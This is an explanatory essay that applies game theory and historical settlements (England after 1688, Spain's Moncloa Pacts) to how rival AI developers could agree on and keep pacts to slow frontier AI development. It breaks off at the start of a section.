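# How safety pacts between rival parties and rival AI developers are made and kept

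## What is a safety pact, and why is it hard to keep?

A safety pact is a negotiated agreement in which rivals each accept limits on their own conduct to hold off a danger they share, while remaining rivals. The companies that build the most capable AI models publicly asked for such limits in the autumn of 2026, while continuing to compete with each other. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the whole industry to slow down. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable AI may become and said that developers must continue to compete.

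The parties to a pact remain rivals, so each can still gain at the other's expense. Two companies that merge no longer can, so they don't need a pact. Defection means breaking a pact, openly or in secret, for one's own advantage. A settlement is a pact that ends a dispute and also sets up lasting rules or institutions. Belgium made one in November 1958, when the governing Christian Social party and its Socialist and Liberal opponents ended a bitter quarrel over state money for Catholic schools. The agreement went beyond subsidies and guaranteed that state and private schools would exist side by side, and Belgian education still rests on that guarantee.

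Pacts differ a good deal depending on who has authority over the rivals. Political parties, like the Belgian ones, share a parliament and an electorate, so a party that cheats soon has to face both. Firms are subject to a state, which can punish them for breaking a contract but can also punish them for agreeing to hold back, since such agreements between rivals may violate competition law. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers for this reason, The Indian Express reported in *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. States have no higher authority to enforce their pacts, but Washington and Moscow opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors in 1987. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites this precedent in discussing AI. Firms can also make a pact with a state, in which case the party with the power to punish is itself a signatory. President Trump and the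 leaders of six technology companies signed such an agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", as opposed to legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard*.

### Frontier developers and the cost of slowing alone

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training, the long computation in which a model learns from data, takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running years ahead. A company with commitments that large needs revenue to match, and will struggle to earn it with the second-best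 product. The developers compete for staff as well as customers, but they also do business with one another. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from Elon Musk, who leads the rival developer xAI, as International Business Times noted in *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

Amodei estimated in a November essay, summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that the leading American developers usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year and may be only half that. Such small leads may come to matter more because developers now use AI systems to help build more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A company whose models speed up its own research could turn a lead of a few weeks into a larger one.

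A developer can race out of caution as well as greed, and its rivals will find it hard to tell which. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. It also argues that a careful company leads others to adopt better practices, and has more influence when it is ahead, but concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), considers this speeding up most of the problem, because Anthropic induces others to race when it races to set an example.

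The developers have discussed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In Amodei's version, companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align them (make them behave as their makers intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also accepted a slower pace than the company could otherwise manage but ruled out a halt, in remarks published in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. A pacing pact is harder to police than a ban, which any training run would breach, because a company that spent five weeks on its checks can always claim that five weeks was adequate.

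In the bad case that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. Actual pauses have been much smaller. OpenAI stopped training its most capable model for a little over two weeks, and spoke of "a real competitive cost". Amodei called Anthropic's own delay of at least six weeks "very substantial". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. These are companies' accounts of their own sacrifices, and there was little sign of a sacrifice in Anthropic's share price. It rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

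### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this situation. In both, developers A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to restrain themselves or to race. The numbers show how much each developer values the outcome, with A's payoff first. The basic argument depends only on how each developer ranks the outcomes.

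The first model is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by showing restraint.

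Trust does not help here, because the more confident A is that B will keep the pact, the more A expects to gain by breaking it. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 5p + (1 − p) from racing. Racing is better by 1 + p, which is positive for every value of p and grows as p grows.

This is a commitment problem, a situation in which both sides want a deal but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Both developers would prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, but neither has any reason to believe the other's promise, at least when they meet only once and nothing outside the game enforces it.

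The dilemma also needs a danger that the players take seriously. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which, in any single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, and nobody in it would want a pact, because both players earn more when both race than when both hold back. The risk that unsafe play builds up over the whole race changes this. Two players who are always safe can expect a total of 59, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Restraint is therefore the better joint policy only if the chance of disaster exceeds 9/68, or about 13 per cent. Much of the public quarrel about slowing AI is about how likely disaster is, and anyone who thinks the danger imaginary will see a safety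 pact as pure loss.

The second model is the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It takes one change, which is to swap the two highest payoffs:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the best outcome for A is mutual restraint. Beating a rival who holds back is worth less, perhaps because the winner of a rushed race has to live with an unsafe system. A does best by matching B's choice. If B restrains, A gets 5 from restraint and 3 from racing, and if B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If p is again the chance that B restrains, A can expect 5p from restraint and 3p + (1 −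 p) from racing, so restraint is better for A when p is above one third.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a starker version, with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing against a restrained rival, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a party does better on average by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. A pact requires less trust when a race looks worse compared with a shared pause.

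### Which game are developers in?

The two games call for different remedies. A prisoner's dilemma requires enforcement. With the payoffs above, a guaranteed penalty of more than 2 for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did, but an inspector who could only report a breach would not change the incentive to race. An assurance game requires reassurance rather than punishment, so each side has to see enough of the other's conduct to believe that it is holding back. A side that relies on reassurance in a prisoner's dilemma leaves itself open to exploitation. Rivals who mistake an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma may give up on a workable pact because no one can supply the enforcement they wrongly think it needs.

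The usual argument for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), lay out its payoffs and reject them, arguing that racing raises several risks to the racer and makes rivals more likely to race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that even the current leader can expect to lose from an uncoordinated race. Nobody can count on staying ahead, since DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with modest resources, reached frontier-level reasoning with far more efficient training.

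Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then a race towards it could provoke war, and losing control of it would threaten the winner's survival too. Both states should then prefer a shared pause. But their own example shows how easily a state in that position can still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If the chance of China building it fell below 10 per cent, the United States would hold back without any change in its values.

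Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated when one game turns into the other. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a state that wins by racing runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The main variable, C, is how bad losing control would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas put the first boundary at a C of about 1.6. Below it, each state does better to race whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each does best to copy the other, as in the assurance game, and above 8.9 each would pause even if its rival raced. If the winner's advantage is 30 per cent smaller, the first boundary drops to about 0.8. Unequal rivals face a further difficulty, because the leader may prefer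 to pause while the state behind sees that pause as its only chance to overtake.

These models describe states, and they fit companies imperfectly. A state whose people die in a catastrophe bears a large part of C. A company, considered purely as a business, can lose no more than its own value, however much harm it does to others, which pushes developers back towards the prisoner's dilemma. But the people who run it would suffer in the catastrophe like everyone else, which pushes developers towards an assurance game. Developers are probably in both games at once, with something close to a prisoner's dilemma over the next product release and something closer to an assurance game over systems that might escape human control. OpenAI's declaration that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future describes the payoffs of an assurance game, but a declaration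 can't establish whether those are the company's real payoffs.

### What a signature is worth

In both tables, a developer that plans to race does better if its rival holds back, getting 5 instead of 1 in the first and 3 instead of 1 in the second. It therefore has good reason to praise restraint, sign the pact and urge others to do the same. A developer that plans to keep its word also has good reason to do these things, so a signature does little to show which kind of developer is signing.

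Musk responded to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right", which, as Grech (2026) pointed out in *Dario Is Right*, required no sacrifice from him. Musk had also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and he now leads one of the competing developers. This does not prove bad faith, since someone who sincerely wants a common pause but does not expect one might both sign the letter and build the company. It may be easier to believe in the sincerity of the 1,386 frontier company employees who signed a pacing statement in July 2026, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites, but employees do not decide when a training run begins.

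Katzke and Futerman classify a public statement as a relatively weak commitment device, because it works only if the embarrassment of going back on it outweighs the gains from defecting. Rivals learn more from an act than from a statement if the act would hurt a company that planned to cheat. Letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees may be one such act, because a cheating company would have more to hide from them. Delaying a training run may be another, but only if outsiders can confirm the delay. Tech Trenches observed that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for its next run or would see the day the run began.

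## When does a promise between rivals enforce itself?

The two developers in the prisoner's dilemma choose only once, so neither can respond if the other breaks the pact. Real rivals release a product, see what the others have done and choose again. If A races this year, B can stop holding back next year, and that prospect may be enough to make A keep the pact. The pact would then be a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps without an outside enforcer because it is better off keeping the agreement than breaking it.

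### Restraint in a repeated game

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every period, with no fixed end. T (for temptation) is the payoff from racing against a restrained rival, R is the payoff from mutual restraint and P is the payoff from mutual racing. In the table these were 5, 3 and 1. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values next period's payoff relative to this period's. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, and a payoff of 1 in every period from today onwards is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10.

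Let both developers follow a rule known as grim trigger. Each holds back as long as everyone has held back so far, and after a single breach each races in every later period. The rule is grim, as Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, because it offers no forgiveness. If A keeps the pact, it earns R in every period. If A breaks it, A earns T once and P from then on. Keeping the pact is at least as good if

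R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the minimum is 2/4, or 0.5, so each player has to care about tomorrow at least half as much as about today. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham derive the same figure from the same payoffs in *Discounted Repeated Games*.

The minimum δ rises with the temptation, T. If T were 20, A would need a δ of 17/19, or about 0.89. The minimum also rises if life without the pact becomes more comfortable. With T at its original value, raising P to 2 would raise the minimum to 0.67. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, cite medieval rulers who mostly honoured their debts because they expected to borrow again. Several major repudiations came when a richer source of funds appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the country's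 Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

The argument also requires that the two sides not know which period is the last. If they do know, neither has anything to lose by racing in it. The threat to race in the last period then cannot deter a breach in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. According to the lecture notes *Game Theory*, trigger strategies avoid this problem because the players always expect that the game may continue. A chance that the game will end has the same effect as impatience. A party with a δ of 0.95 that sees a 10 per cent chance of the game ending each period should act as if its δ were 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. A promise is harder to sustain in a race with a visible finishing line, because everyone can see the last period coming.

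### Slow detection and a decisive win

So far B has learned of a breach after one period. The detection lag, the time between a defection and the moment the other parties learn of it, may be longer. If it lasts k periods, A collects T for all of them before the punishment begins, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the same payoffs, δ has to be at least 0.71 for a lag of two periods and 0.84 for a lag of four. A company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year has a yearly δ of about 0.91, so it would keep this pact even if a breach went undetected for seven years. If the temptation payoff were 20 instead of 5, it would keep the pact only if breaches were detected within about 14 months.

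Slow detection does far more harm when a breach can end the contest. Suppose that by the time B responds, there is a chance q that A has already won for good and will earn 5 in every later period. Otherwise the punishment begins as before. With a lag of one period, A's expected payoff in each later period is 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, and the pact holds if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 + 4q)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q). The table gives the lowest δ that sustains restraint for different lags and different values of q.

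| Detection lag | q = 0 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | none |
| 2 periods | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 | none |
| 4 periods | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | none |

At a q of 0.5 the minimum discount factor reaches 1, which is higher than any party's. Above that q, patience strengthens the incentive to break the pact, because a patient party cares more about permanent victory as well as future punishment. With a one-period lag and a q of 0.75, breaking the pact is worth 11 more than keeping it to a party with a δ of 0.9, and 101 more to a party with a δ of 0.99.

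A race that may have a single winner therefore differs from ordinary competition, in which a firm that loses one round can compete in the next. A longer detection lag also raises q. If every month of secret racing brings a 10 per cent chance of a decisive win, q passes one half in the seventh month, and with any longer lag even an infinitely patient rival would cheat.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes the extreme case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Fearon points out that meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because the one who is cheated may not be there to retaliate. Two states can be in the same position. Suppose that whoever attacks first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and that each side loses the equivalent of 8 per cent of the prize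 by fighting. Each can then expect 52 per cent from a surprise attack, and no division of the prize gives both that much. An even split would still be better for both than a war they entered together, from which each could expect 42 per cent.

Fearon doubted that real cases are often this stark. Even in July 1914, European leaders, who held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, did not think that one side would want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. Fearon thought it more plausible that such advantages shrink the set of workable deals. How much a developer values victory can also matter as much as its chance of winning. A decisive win may be worth less than 5, and if an unsafe victory were worth only 3 a period, a patient enough party would keep the pact at any q below 1.

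### Promises when power is shifting

A pact can fail even if nobody can cheat in secret. Fearon's second case involves a weak party that expects to become strong. It would promise today to be generous later, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. The other side can foresee this, and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other or changes its motives.

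In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when a deal becomes impossible. As an illustration, suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 a year. Both have a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war would permanently settle who gets the prize but destroy a fifth of its value, leaving 8. The leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but from next year the rising state will have that chance instead.

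If the leader fights now, it can expect 70 per cent of 8, or 5.6. From next year the rising state could expect the same 5.6 from fighting, so it will never settle for less. That leaves the leader at most 4.4, which is worth 3.96 today. Even if the rising state also gives up all of this year's prize, it can credibly offer only 4.96. The leader therefore fights, although war destroys 2 that the two could have shared. If the rising state expected only to match the leader's strength, it could credibly offer 6.4, and the leader would accept.

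Powell found that bargaining generally breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. First-strike advantages have the same effect, because a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to attack first. Bargaining can also break down over a concession that is itself a source of power. Small changes in territory need not cause a war, but Powell showed that giving up a mountain pass can, if it makes the other side suddenly stronger.

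*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing for superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Recursive self-improvement could produce the large, rapid shifts in power that worry Powell, between companies as well as states. A clause allowing the parties to revisit the terms later would not reassure the weaker side, because it fears that later bargaining. A pacing pact helps here because, as long as it holds, it slows the shifts in power that might give someone a reason to break it.

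### Tying hands and giving hostages

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom. The book's central idea was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

Suppose a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a car signs a contract to forfeit $5,000 to a third person if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than the car is worth to them, so the seller can believe that $16,000 is the limit. A party to a pact can bind itself in the same way by depositing money that it loses if it defects. A deposit of just over 2 would be enough in the one-shot game, but it has to be much larger if defection could bring permanent victory. In the example above with a q of 0.75 and a δ of 0.9, it would have to be at least 11.

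A party can also bind itself by delegating a decision. A government that would be tempted to cut interest rates before an election can leave the decision to an independent central bank, but it gives up very little control if it can dismiss the bank's governor at will. Similarly, if an AI developer let an outside board decide when to start a training run, the firmness of that commitment would depend on who could replace the board.

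Parties can also exchange hostages, which in economics means anything valuable that one side loses if it breaks its word. Oliver Williamson, the economist most associated with the idea, advised bargainers to give credible commitments as well as demand them, in a passage that North and Weingast quote. A supplier might build a factory that is useful to only one customer, while the customer buys machinery that works only with that supplier's parts. Each would then lose an investment if the relationship ended. A hostage lowers the gain from cheating and can compensate the victim. Like other acts that require a sacrifice, giving one may also reveal a party's intentions.

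The holder of a hostage may invent a breach to keep it, so the hostage should be worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. Trade between rivals serves as a hostage only if breaking the pact would put that trade at risk. Anthropic's rental of data-centre capacity from Musk, for example, would not help enforce a safety pact between them if the rent and computing power kept flowing after one of them broke it.

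### England after 1688

A party strong enough to seize the hostages or dismiss the delegates needs firmer constraints. North and Weingast studied this problem in the English Crown's borrowing. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628. The Crown also broke its word when it sold titles. James offered the rank of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number, but then sold more at lower prices, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

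The Stuart kings expected to need loans again, so the repeated-game argument suggests that they should have protected their reputation. North and Weingast explain their failure to do so by arguing that a ruler whose survival is at stake discounts the future heavily. Frequent and increasingly expensive wars made default more tempting and rulers less patient. A developer close to bankruptcy might reason the same way, even if it had carefully kept its promises in better years.

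In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, opponents of James II drove him out, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on new conditions. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with money to lend. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a new tax to pay the interest. From 1694 much of the lending went through the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's approval. The Bank would have had to stop its own payments if the government stopped paying it, so a default would have cut off the king's own funds.

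Parliament also made default less tempting by granting the Crown enough tax revenue, which William could use to fight France. The threat of removal was believable because Charles I and James II had both lost the throne. North and Weingast saw these institutions as a supplement to reputation, needed when reputation fails. They pointed to the capital market as evidence. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

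Economic historians have disputed this account ever since. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, lists evidence that returns on farmland stayed stable throughout the upheavals, and that access to credit improved either before 1688 or decades after it. Koyama thinks the revolution produced a solid coalition of elites more than it made property secure. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) rejects the idea of a clever compromise and attributes the outcome to the rise of landowners who did not depend on royal favours.

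Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends a narrower version, arguing that the Crown's promises had been least reliable in its dealings with Parliament and that the main innovation was to grant taxes for short periods. James II had held most revenues for life. William received the customs duties for two successive six-month terms, then for terms of one, four and five years. Cox estimates that, early in each reign, Parliament could cut off about 7 per cent of James's income and 69 per cent of William's. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685. They had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700.

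The war with France accounts for some of that increase, but the Stuarts also fought wars and failed to raise money on this scale. Cox's explanation also fits the theory of repeated games better than a general appeal to secure rights does. A king whose grant runs out in six months stands to lose a lot of money soon after he breaks a promise, and he has to earn each renewal. Parties to other pacts could copy this by granting the pact's benefits, such as an exemption from competition law, for short renewable terms.

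### Limits that everyone can see

Parliament could threaten to remove a king only if enough of its members would act together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose that each of two groups loses 3 from a ruler's abuse, and that a group loses 1 by resisting, which succeeds only if both resist. Neither group will resist alone, but each gains on average by resisting if the chance that the other will join is above one in three. The groups that enforce limits on the ruler are therefore in an assurance game themselves. A ruler can exploit this by abusing only one group and either leaving the other alone or sharing the proceeds with it.

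In the 1680s the Stuart kings issued new charters to many boroughs, which changed who could vote there. Those boroughs elected 104 members of Parliament, only one of them a Whig, the party that had opposed the king. The Tories, who supported the Crown, let this happen. When James II turned on the Tories as well, they joined the Whigs and he lost the throne. The settlement that followed publicly stated which acts would justify resistance, which gave each party more reason to expect the other to respond to the next violation.

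A useful limit is therefore one that a violator has to cross in plain view of outsiders, and preferably early. The Mutiny Act of 1689 made it illegal to form a standing army without Parliament's consent. As Cox notes, a king who wanted to crush Parliament by force would then have had to break the law early, giving the other side more time to organise. A pact that bans training runs above a stated size would set this kind of limit, while a promise to take adequate time over safety checks would not.

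Rulers have sometimes strengthened the groups that police them. According to notes at adambrown.info on a study by Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, medieval rulers gained from merchant guilds because organised merchants made the rulers' promises more credible. Trade grew after the guilds formed, which is evidence against the view that they were simply cartels. Some guilds that survived into the era of modern states, however, later exploited their position. Parties that cannot organise their own enforcers may look for an outside guarantor, as the two sides in a civil war often do.

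### Objections

One complaint about repeated games is that they can explain almost anything. Game theorists have a family of results called folk theorems. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, sets out the simplest, in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to the one-shot equilibrium. *Repeated Games* gives a broader version, which covers any feasible payoffs above the minimum that each player can guarantee itself. Patient developers could thus sustain a lopsided pact in which B always holds back and A races every third period. A would average 3.67 and B would average 2, both better than the 1 each would get if both always raced. Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

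The theory therefore can't predict that rivals will cooperate, but it can rule some pacts out. In this game, a payoff of 1 is the worst that B can impose on A, since A can always get at least that much by racing. If the threat of getting 1 for ever doesn't deter A, no other threat within the game will, so a different punishment can't lower the minimum values of δ. Negotiation is useful even if signing binds nobody, because the parties have to choose one of the many possible arrangements and make sure that everyone has the same one in mind.

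A threat to punish forever is also hard to believe. After a breach, both sides would earn 3 by forgiving and only 1 by continuing the punishment, so they have every reason to start again, and a party that foresees this has little to fear from cheating. One answer is for the cheat to hold back for one period while the victim races, after which both return to restraint. The victim earns 5 during the punishment, so it has no wish to cut it short. The cheat accepts a payoff of 0 for that period because doing so gets it back to 3. This arrangement requires a δ of at least 0.67 instead of 0.5. It works less well for a safety pact, because a victim that races adds to the danger the pact was meant to reduce, so a fine would be a better punishment. A cheat that has gained a decisive lead will not accept either punishment.

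Under grim trigger, one false alarm ends the pact. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that in each period there is a 5 per cent chance that one side wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. These errors reduce the pact's value to each side from 30 to about 23.8. If the parties instead race for two periods after an alarm and then resume restraint, the pact is worth about 28.4, and neither side gains by cheating. A single period of racing would be too short to deter cheating.

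Leniency makes the pact more vulnerable to a decisive win. With the same numbers, grim trigger deters cheating as long as q is below about 27 per cent, while the two-period punishment deters it only if q is below about 4 per cent. Better inspection would ease this trade-off, because harsh punishment does less harm when false alarms are rare.

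## How does a crisis bring rivals to a settlement?

The theory of repeated games helps identify which pacts rivals could keep, but it does not explain why parties that have fought for decades suddenly agree on one. The sociologists Michael Burton and John Higley proposed an explanation for national politics in *Elite Settlements*, which compares England in 1688–89, Sweden in 1809, Colombia in 1957–58 and Venezuela in 1958. They called each case an elite settlement, a sudden, broad compromise between warring political leaderships that makes politics stable. Their "elites" are people whose positions in powerful organisations let them regularly affect national politics, so generals and union leaders count as well as party leaders.

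### Conflict, crisis and quick talks

*Democratic Transitions and Democratic Breakdowns* (Higley and Burton, 1988) begins with countries whose leaders share few rules of political conduct and have little contact across factional lines. Each faction fears losing everything if another becomes dominant. Jailing opponents or seizing their property is then often rational, because a faction that loses one struggle may not survive to contest the next. Higley and Burton think most countries start and stay this way, whatever happens to their economies.

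In their account of how a few countries escaped, a long conflict first harms every side badly and nobody wins. In Sweden, two factions, the Hats and the Caps, struggled for power through much of the eighteenth century. An abrupt crisis then makes carrying on look dangerous. Sweden's came in 1808, when Russia defeated it badly while its economy was in disarray. A handful of experienced leaders, each with authority over a major faction, then negotiate quickly and partly in secret, and compromise on the issues most likely to cause violence. In England and Sweden, it probably helped that most people were not politically organised, which left the leaders free to make concessions.

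After a settlement the factions still compete, but losing a vote no longer means prison or exile. As in the repeated game, leaders accept decisions they dislike because they expect to get their way on other matters they consider vital, and they would put that at risk by breaking the settlement.

### The hurting stalemate

The political scientist William Zartman studied the same moment in wars. In *Ripeness revisited* (2007), he argues that negotiations begin when both sides are in a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that hurts both and that neither can escape by escalating. Each must also see a way out, meaning it believes that a deal is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps by setting a deadline.

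The parties' own perception of a stalemate is what counts, however strong or weak the evidence for it looks to outsiders. They can perceive one early. In South Africa, the government and its opponents negotiated between 1990 and 1994 more because both foresaw a catastrophe than because of the casualties they had already suffered. This is an encouraging precedent for a safety pact, which has to come before the disaster. But Zartman thinks such early deals are hard to reach, because the conflict usually has to get worse before the parties feel enough pain.

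Zartman describes the change as a move from the prisoner's dilemma to the game of Chicken, in which mutual conflict is the worst outcome for both sides. This swaps the two lowest of the payoffs used earlier, so that holding back alone is worth 1 and mutual conflict is worth 0. A side that expects its rival to fight now does better by holding back. But a side that expects its rival to hold back still gets 5 by fighting and 3 by holding back. The pain of conflict therefore gives the parties a reason to talk without removing the temptation to defect.

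Zartman therefore claims only that ripeness explains why talks start, not why they succeed. Agreements that rest only on the pain of a stalemate tend to break down once one side thinks it can win after all, as happened in Vietnam between 1973 and 1975. To last, an agreement has to offer both sides something better than their previous situation and deal with the grievances that started the conflict.

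Another hypothesis is that an economic crisis may produce a settlement if there are only a few major groups, they have fought hard without result, and none was much stronger than the others beforehand. The last condition makes sense because a dominant group can push the costs of a crisis onto its rivals and has little need to bargain with them.

### Pacts at the end of dictatorships

Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter described similar bargains in 1986, in a study of how authoritarian governments in southern Europe and Latin America gave way to democracy. They defined a pact as an agreement among a select group of actors that redefines the rules for exercising power and guarantees the vital interests of everyone who joins. For example, officers of the old regime might be protected from prosecution while the opposition gets free elections. They thought that pacts made a successful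 transition more likely but that some countries managed without them. They also warned that a democracy may begin by undemocratic means, because pacts restrict competition and limit leaders' accountability to the public.

Higley and Burton welcomed the attention to leaders' choices but objected that if transitions depend on choices that could have gone either way, nobody can predict which new democracies will last. Their own theory predicts that a democracy remains fragile until its elites have reached a settlement or gradually come to accept the same rules.

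### Spain's Moncloa Pacts

Spain was in an economic crisis when it held its first free election in four decades in June 1977, less than two years after the death of its dictator, Francisco Franco. Investment was falling, unemployment was rising, and the country had a large trade deficit. The economic agreement that the parties signed that October, *Acuerdo sobre Medidas Económicas* (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes, 1977), assumed that prices would rise by about 30 per cent over the year.

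The preceding conflict had hurt both sides. *Los sindicatos en la democracia* (Redero San Román, 2008) cites a government count of almost 17,500 strikes in the first three months of 1976 and puts the total for the year at about 40,000. The opposition wanted a clean break with the dictatorship, while the government wanted to reform it from within. In November 1976 the unions called a one-day general strike, partly to obstruct the government's reform bill. The strike only partly succeeded, and the unions stopped trying to force a break, but it also showed the government that it could not carry out its reforms without the opposition. This was close to Zartman's stalemate, although the civil war of the 1930s, Spain's most destructive conflict, had ended in outright victory for Franco.

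Power in parliament was also fairly evenly balanced. Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez had no majority, and in September 1977 a motion from the governing party passed by only 153 votes to 135, with 37 abstentions, as Callejas (1977) reported in *Ganó UCD*. According to *Los Pactos de la Moncloa* (2011), a study of the parliamentary debates, the election result and the depth of the crisis together forced Suárez to seek agreement.

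Enrique Fuentes Quintana, Spain's deputy prime minister for the economy, first proposed a "social pact" to the unions and the parties of the left. They refused because they expected workers to bear most of the cost, as Araya Gómez recounts in *«Asegurar el pan y la libertad»*. Fuentes Quintana feared for the new democracy because he believed the economic crisis of the 1930s had helped destroy the previous one, the Second Republic. He then linked economic restraint to political reform, which gave the left something to gain.

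The talks were fast. The cabinet approved a draft programme on 6 October and gave it to the parties on the 8th, according to El País' *Resumen del programa económico aprobado en la Moncloa* (1977). By the 9th they had agreed on the main points, and on the 25th they signed the economic agreement at the Moncloa Palace, the prime minister's residence. The talks were less secret than the theory predicts, since El País printed a summary before anyone had signed.

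The ten signatories were all party politicians. They included Suárez, Felipe González of the Socialist Party, Catalan and Basque nationalists, and Manuel Fraga, a former minister under Franco. Santiago Carrillo signed for the Communist Party, which had been legal for only six months. No union or employers' organisation took part in the talks or signed the agreement, even though its central promise concerned wages.

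### What each side gave up

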